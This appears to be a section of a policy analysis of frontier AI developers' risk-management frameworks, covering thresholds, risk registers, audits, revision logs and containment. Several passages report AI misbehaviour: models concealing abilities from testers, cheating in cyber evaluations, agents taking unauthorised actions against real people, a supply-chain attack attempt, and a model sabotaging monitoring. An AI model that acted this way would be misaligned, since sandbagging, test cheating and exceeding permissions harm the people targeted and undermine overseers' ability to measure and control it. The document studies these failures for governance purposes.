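Guide 51 also ranks safeguards, with safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. For a model, safe design might mean keeping dangerous material out of its training data, while a filter on its answers is more like a protective device. But the ranking doesn't apply neatly to models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, studied this kind of data filtering in openly available protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily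 durable if someone trains the model further. A developer therefore has reason to combine several safeguards, but should still explain its choice.

### Too little data for probabilities

Developers can fairly claim that they have less evidence to work with than older industries. Ziosi and colleagues note that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours equals about one in 114,000 years of operation for a single aircraft. Engineers can't wait that long to check a design, so they rely on failure rates for its parts. AI developers don't have equivalent failure rates.

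Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents. Developers can't rely on this if the first accident might be irreversible. Unlike a faulty engine part, a model might also conceal its abilities from the people trying to measure them.

All this excuses a developer from making precise estimates, but the developer can still set a limit in words. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An engineer could look for breaches of that rule without knowing any probabilities. At Anthropic, the setting that turned off the biological weapons filters on the human feedback platforms also turned off logging. A rule that no single setting may disable both a safeguard and the record of what it missed would have given someone grounds to reject that arrangement, however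 unlikely an attack seemed.

Naming an owner requires no data at all. Four of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study nevertheless score zero for risk owners.

Some of the risks aren't new either. Companies have dealt with stolen passwords and forgotten contractor accounts for decades. A developer could therefore put a rough likelihood on SEC-07, the invented entry about stolen model weights, while admitting that it has no reliable figure for a new kind of biological weapon.

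### Attackers and lawsuits

Secrecy is easier to justify for some tools than for others. A full risk register would show a thief where the company is vulnerable, and some indicators would help attackers too. If a company announces that it closes an account after five suspicious requests, attackers will stop at four. But a risk appetite statement gives the highest yearly chance of a disaster that the company will accept, and nobody could use that figure to cause one.

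A company can disclose the structure of even its risk register while keeping the contents private. It could publish, for example, "We track 64 severe risks, each with an owner. Four are above their ceilings, the longest for 45 days." A thief couldn't use this to identify the four. Outsiders would learn that the company keeps count, and could ask questions if the four became nine a year later.

Companies already disclose more than this. Microsoft tells investors how often it assesses its main risks, and Anthropic has admitted that its additional security on model weights offers only weak protection in one of its sabotage scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues recommend clear rules for what companies may redact, because each developer now largely decides how much detail to give.

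The fear of lawsuits is better founded. After a catastrophe, a lawyer could tell a jury that the company had accepted, in writing, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing thousands of people. A competitor that had never written down a number would not face that argument, even if it had taken a much larger risk.

Airlines and aircraft makers are in a better position because the regulator sets the limit for aviation. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that for AI, too, the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The committee lists the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

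An official limit on risk would remove much of the legal reason developers have for not saying how much risk they accept. Until governments set one, every developer that releases a model is deciding how much risk other people will bear. A lawyer might reasonably advise a developer against publishing that risk as a probability, but would have a harder time objecting to a statement that no single failure should be able to cause mass deaths.

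### Thresholds in place of rating grids

The developers are largely right here. On the scoring scale used for SEC-07, a likelihood of 1 covers everything below 1% a year, so a 1 in 200 chance of a pandemic and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance would both be rated 1 × 5 = 5. A model could make the pandemic thousands of times more likely without changing its rating in the register. A capability threshold can catch that change, because testers can see that the model now helps with steps it used to get wrong.

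With a threshold, staff also know what to do next. Meta's framework links its thresholds to stopping development, withholding release, or releasing. A score of 5 in a risk register triggers no such action unless the company has also set a ceiling.

But somebody still has to decide how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. Suppose a model crosses a threshold for biological weapons, and the company adds safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous attempts. If ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each would have a 5% chance of success with the model's full help, the expected number of successes falls to 0.005 a year (10 × 0.05 × 0.01). If a thousand people try, the expected number is 0.5 a year, a hundred times as many with the same threshold and safeguards.

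A company with a stated limit of 0.01 expected successes a year would notice that its safeguards were good enough for ten attackers but far too weak for a thousand. Without a limit, it can only report that it has applied the safeguards its framework requires.

Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks connect thresholds to risk only implicitly and seldom justify where they set them. They consider Anthropic one of the most explicit, because it said it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. That explains why there are several levels, but not why the danger at any particular level is acceptable.

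Thresholds create another problem when a company decides that a new model is similar enough to an old one to need less testing. ISO 14971 allows the maker of a medical device to reuse the analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically checking how the differences could create hazards. Meta and Anthropic also compare new models with existing ones, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether either company checks the differences this way. Without this check, a company could overlook an important difference, such as new access to the internet, which could make a model much more dangerous than a predecessor with the same test scores.

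### Better practice in private

Some developers probably manage risk better than their documents suggest. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge this several times, noting for example that companies may record internally how they compare test results with thresholds. A framework is a short public document, so it would not include every internal record.

A company's private practice can also be worse than its documents. Anthropic listed its filters among its safeguards against biological weapons while those filters were off on its feedback platforms. Without access to internal records, outsiders can't tell whether a company's documents understate or overstate its care.

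An audit could settle much of this, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the main trade-offs. Auditors can give better assurance if they see technical material such as logs and monitoring systems, but wider access increases the risk of a leak. Using the company's own staff reduces that risk, but they are less independent than an outside firm. More frequent audits keep the findings current but interrupt the development and safety teams. A company can adjust these choices as its models become more capable.

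A small company might reasonably start with one audit a year of its most important safeguards. For SEC-07, the auditors could stage a theft and report only whether the security team stopped it in time. The seven frameworks that score zero for internal audit don't include even a yearly audit like this.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed that outside scrutiny is possible too, but it still depends heavily on companies agreeing to it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee it access to models before release. Such cooperation also doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or act when AISI's assessment differs from its own.

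Not having an audit is a failing in itself, whatever a developer's private records contain, because a developer with excellent records has the most to gain from letting an auditor confirm that they are excellent.

### Known practices and missing methods

SaferAI's results help to separate an adoption gap, where at least one company has committed to a good practice and others haven't, from an innovation gap, where no company has, perhaps because nobody knows how. The table estimates the adoption gap as the distance from the median score to the peer ceiling, which combines every company's best commitments. The distance from the ceiling to 100% is a rough upper estimate of the innovation gap.

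| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Adoption gap | Possible innovation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points | 46 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 53 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 11 points | 72 points |

A typical developer could make up more than two thirds of its shortfall in governance (55 of 80 points) by adopting practices its competitors already use, so it can't easily blame most of the shortfall on the state of the science.

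Risk analysis looks very different, but the 72 points overstate how much of the problem is scientific. Setting a risk tolerance is part of this dimension, and xAI's draft framework scored far higher on it than any framework in SaferAI's study. xAI later replaced that draft, though keeping it would not have required a scientific breakthrough.

Other parts of the gap are harder to close. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' plans for loss of control mostly describe open research directions and include few safeguards that a company could put in place now. Converting a test score into a probability of real harm is also an unsolved problem. A developer that admits this is being honest, and should leave a larger safety margin to account for the uncertainty.

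*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* helps to assign responsibility by separating three kinds of problem: those with no scientific or technical consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with or challenges established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it properly.

There seems to be no consensus on how to turn test scores into probabilities, and no company can be expected to solve that problem alone. Using capability thresholds in place of likelihoods conflicts with established practice, and both sides may have to change. Standards bodies could learn from the thresholds, and developers could explain what level of risk they are based on. A company without a risk owner has failed to do something well understood, and only the company can fix that.

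The paper leaves out governance, recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable. Its list therefore doesn't include missing owners or audits, even though they fit the description of poor implementation. The paper also warns that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers have explored less.

### Risks that nobody adds up

Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how it will account for combinations and sequences of risks. But safety frameworks mostly set separate thresholds for separate dangers. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether a company's tiers for different dangers represent similar amounts of risk, so readers can't add the tiers up to estimate the combined risk.

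Small risks can add up to more than a board would accept. If a company allows a 1% yearly chance of each of four independent catastrophes, the chance of at least one is about 3.9% a year (1 − 0.99⁴). If the board wanted to keep the total below 2%, the company would be at nearly twice that limit even though each risk was within its own.

Risks at an AI company are also unlikely to be independent, because the same safeguards limit many of them. In SEC-07, a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its biological filters, and the company could no longer monitor him or close his account. That one theft would increase the risks in several other entries. A model that sabotaged the company's monitoring could have a similar effect.

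Anthropic's Risk Reports are an improvement because they bring several catastrophic risks into one document. But the February summary rates each risk separately, and ratings such as "very low" and "low, with substantial uncertainty" would be hard to add together.

A company could start with a simpler exercise that needs no probabilities. It could list its main safeguards and, beside each one, every risk that would increase if that safeguard failed. If six risks appeared beside the security of the model weights, a director would see that a single security failure would increase all six. This is ordinary enterprise risk management, and a company can do it even if an exact total is difficult to calculate.

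### Revisions without reasons

One advantage of frameworks over formal standards is that developers revise them often. A developer that never changed its framework would soon be testing for the wrong things. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic released five versions of its policy in 2026.

The standards also expect an organisation to keep making its risk management more suitable, adequate and effective. Frameworks usually provide for updates, but Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that had become vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. When Google DeepMind removed its "2x" example and xAI removed its draft thresholds, for instance, outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

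A change log would make this much easier. For each change, it would give the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the person who approved it. Most companies must already have this information, since someone drafted the change and someone else agreed to it. Anthropic's long explanation of why it withdrew its pause commitment shows that a developer can defend even an unpopular revision in public. Critics disagreed with the reasons, but they could assess them because Anthropic had published them.

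Google DeepMind and xAI made these two changes before SB 53 took effect. The law should help, because it requires large developers to publish a justification when they make a material change. But the company is the first to judge whether a change is material, and an employee who replaces "would" with "may" in a single sentence might not think it is. A log of every change would not depend on that judgment.

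### Practices that have fallen behind

Some practices that were reasonable a year or two ago no longer work well enough. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI warned that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. It was especially concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

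Organising risk checks around a release date is a problem because models can pose risks before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September was still in training. If a company opens a risk register entry only when it prepares to release a model, the most dangerous period may already have begun.

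AISI's other work in 2026 shows how difficult it has become to test and contain these models. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber abilities. It also found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed the measured abilities of AI agents. A developer could therefore record a green rating on a risk indicator because it had set the limit on computing power too low.

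AISI has also had trouble with containment. During one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services the target relies on). On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

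If a government body that specialises in testing these models can lose control of a test, a similar failure at a company doesn't prove the company was careless. But it does mean developers can't treat containment as a solved problem and leave it off their lists of risks. AISI plans to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It says it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers.
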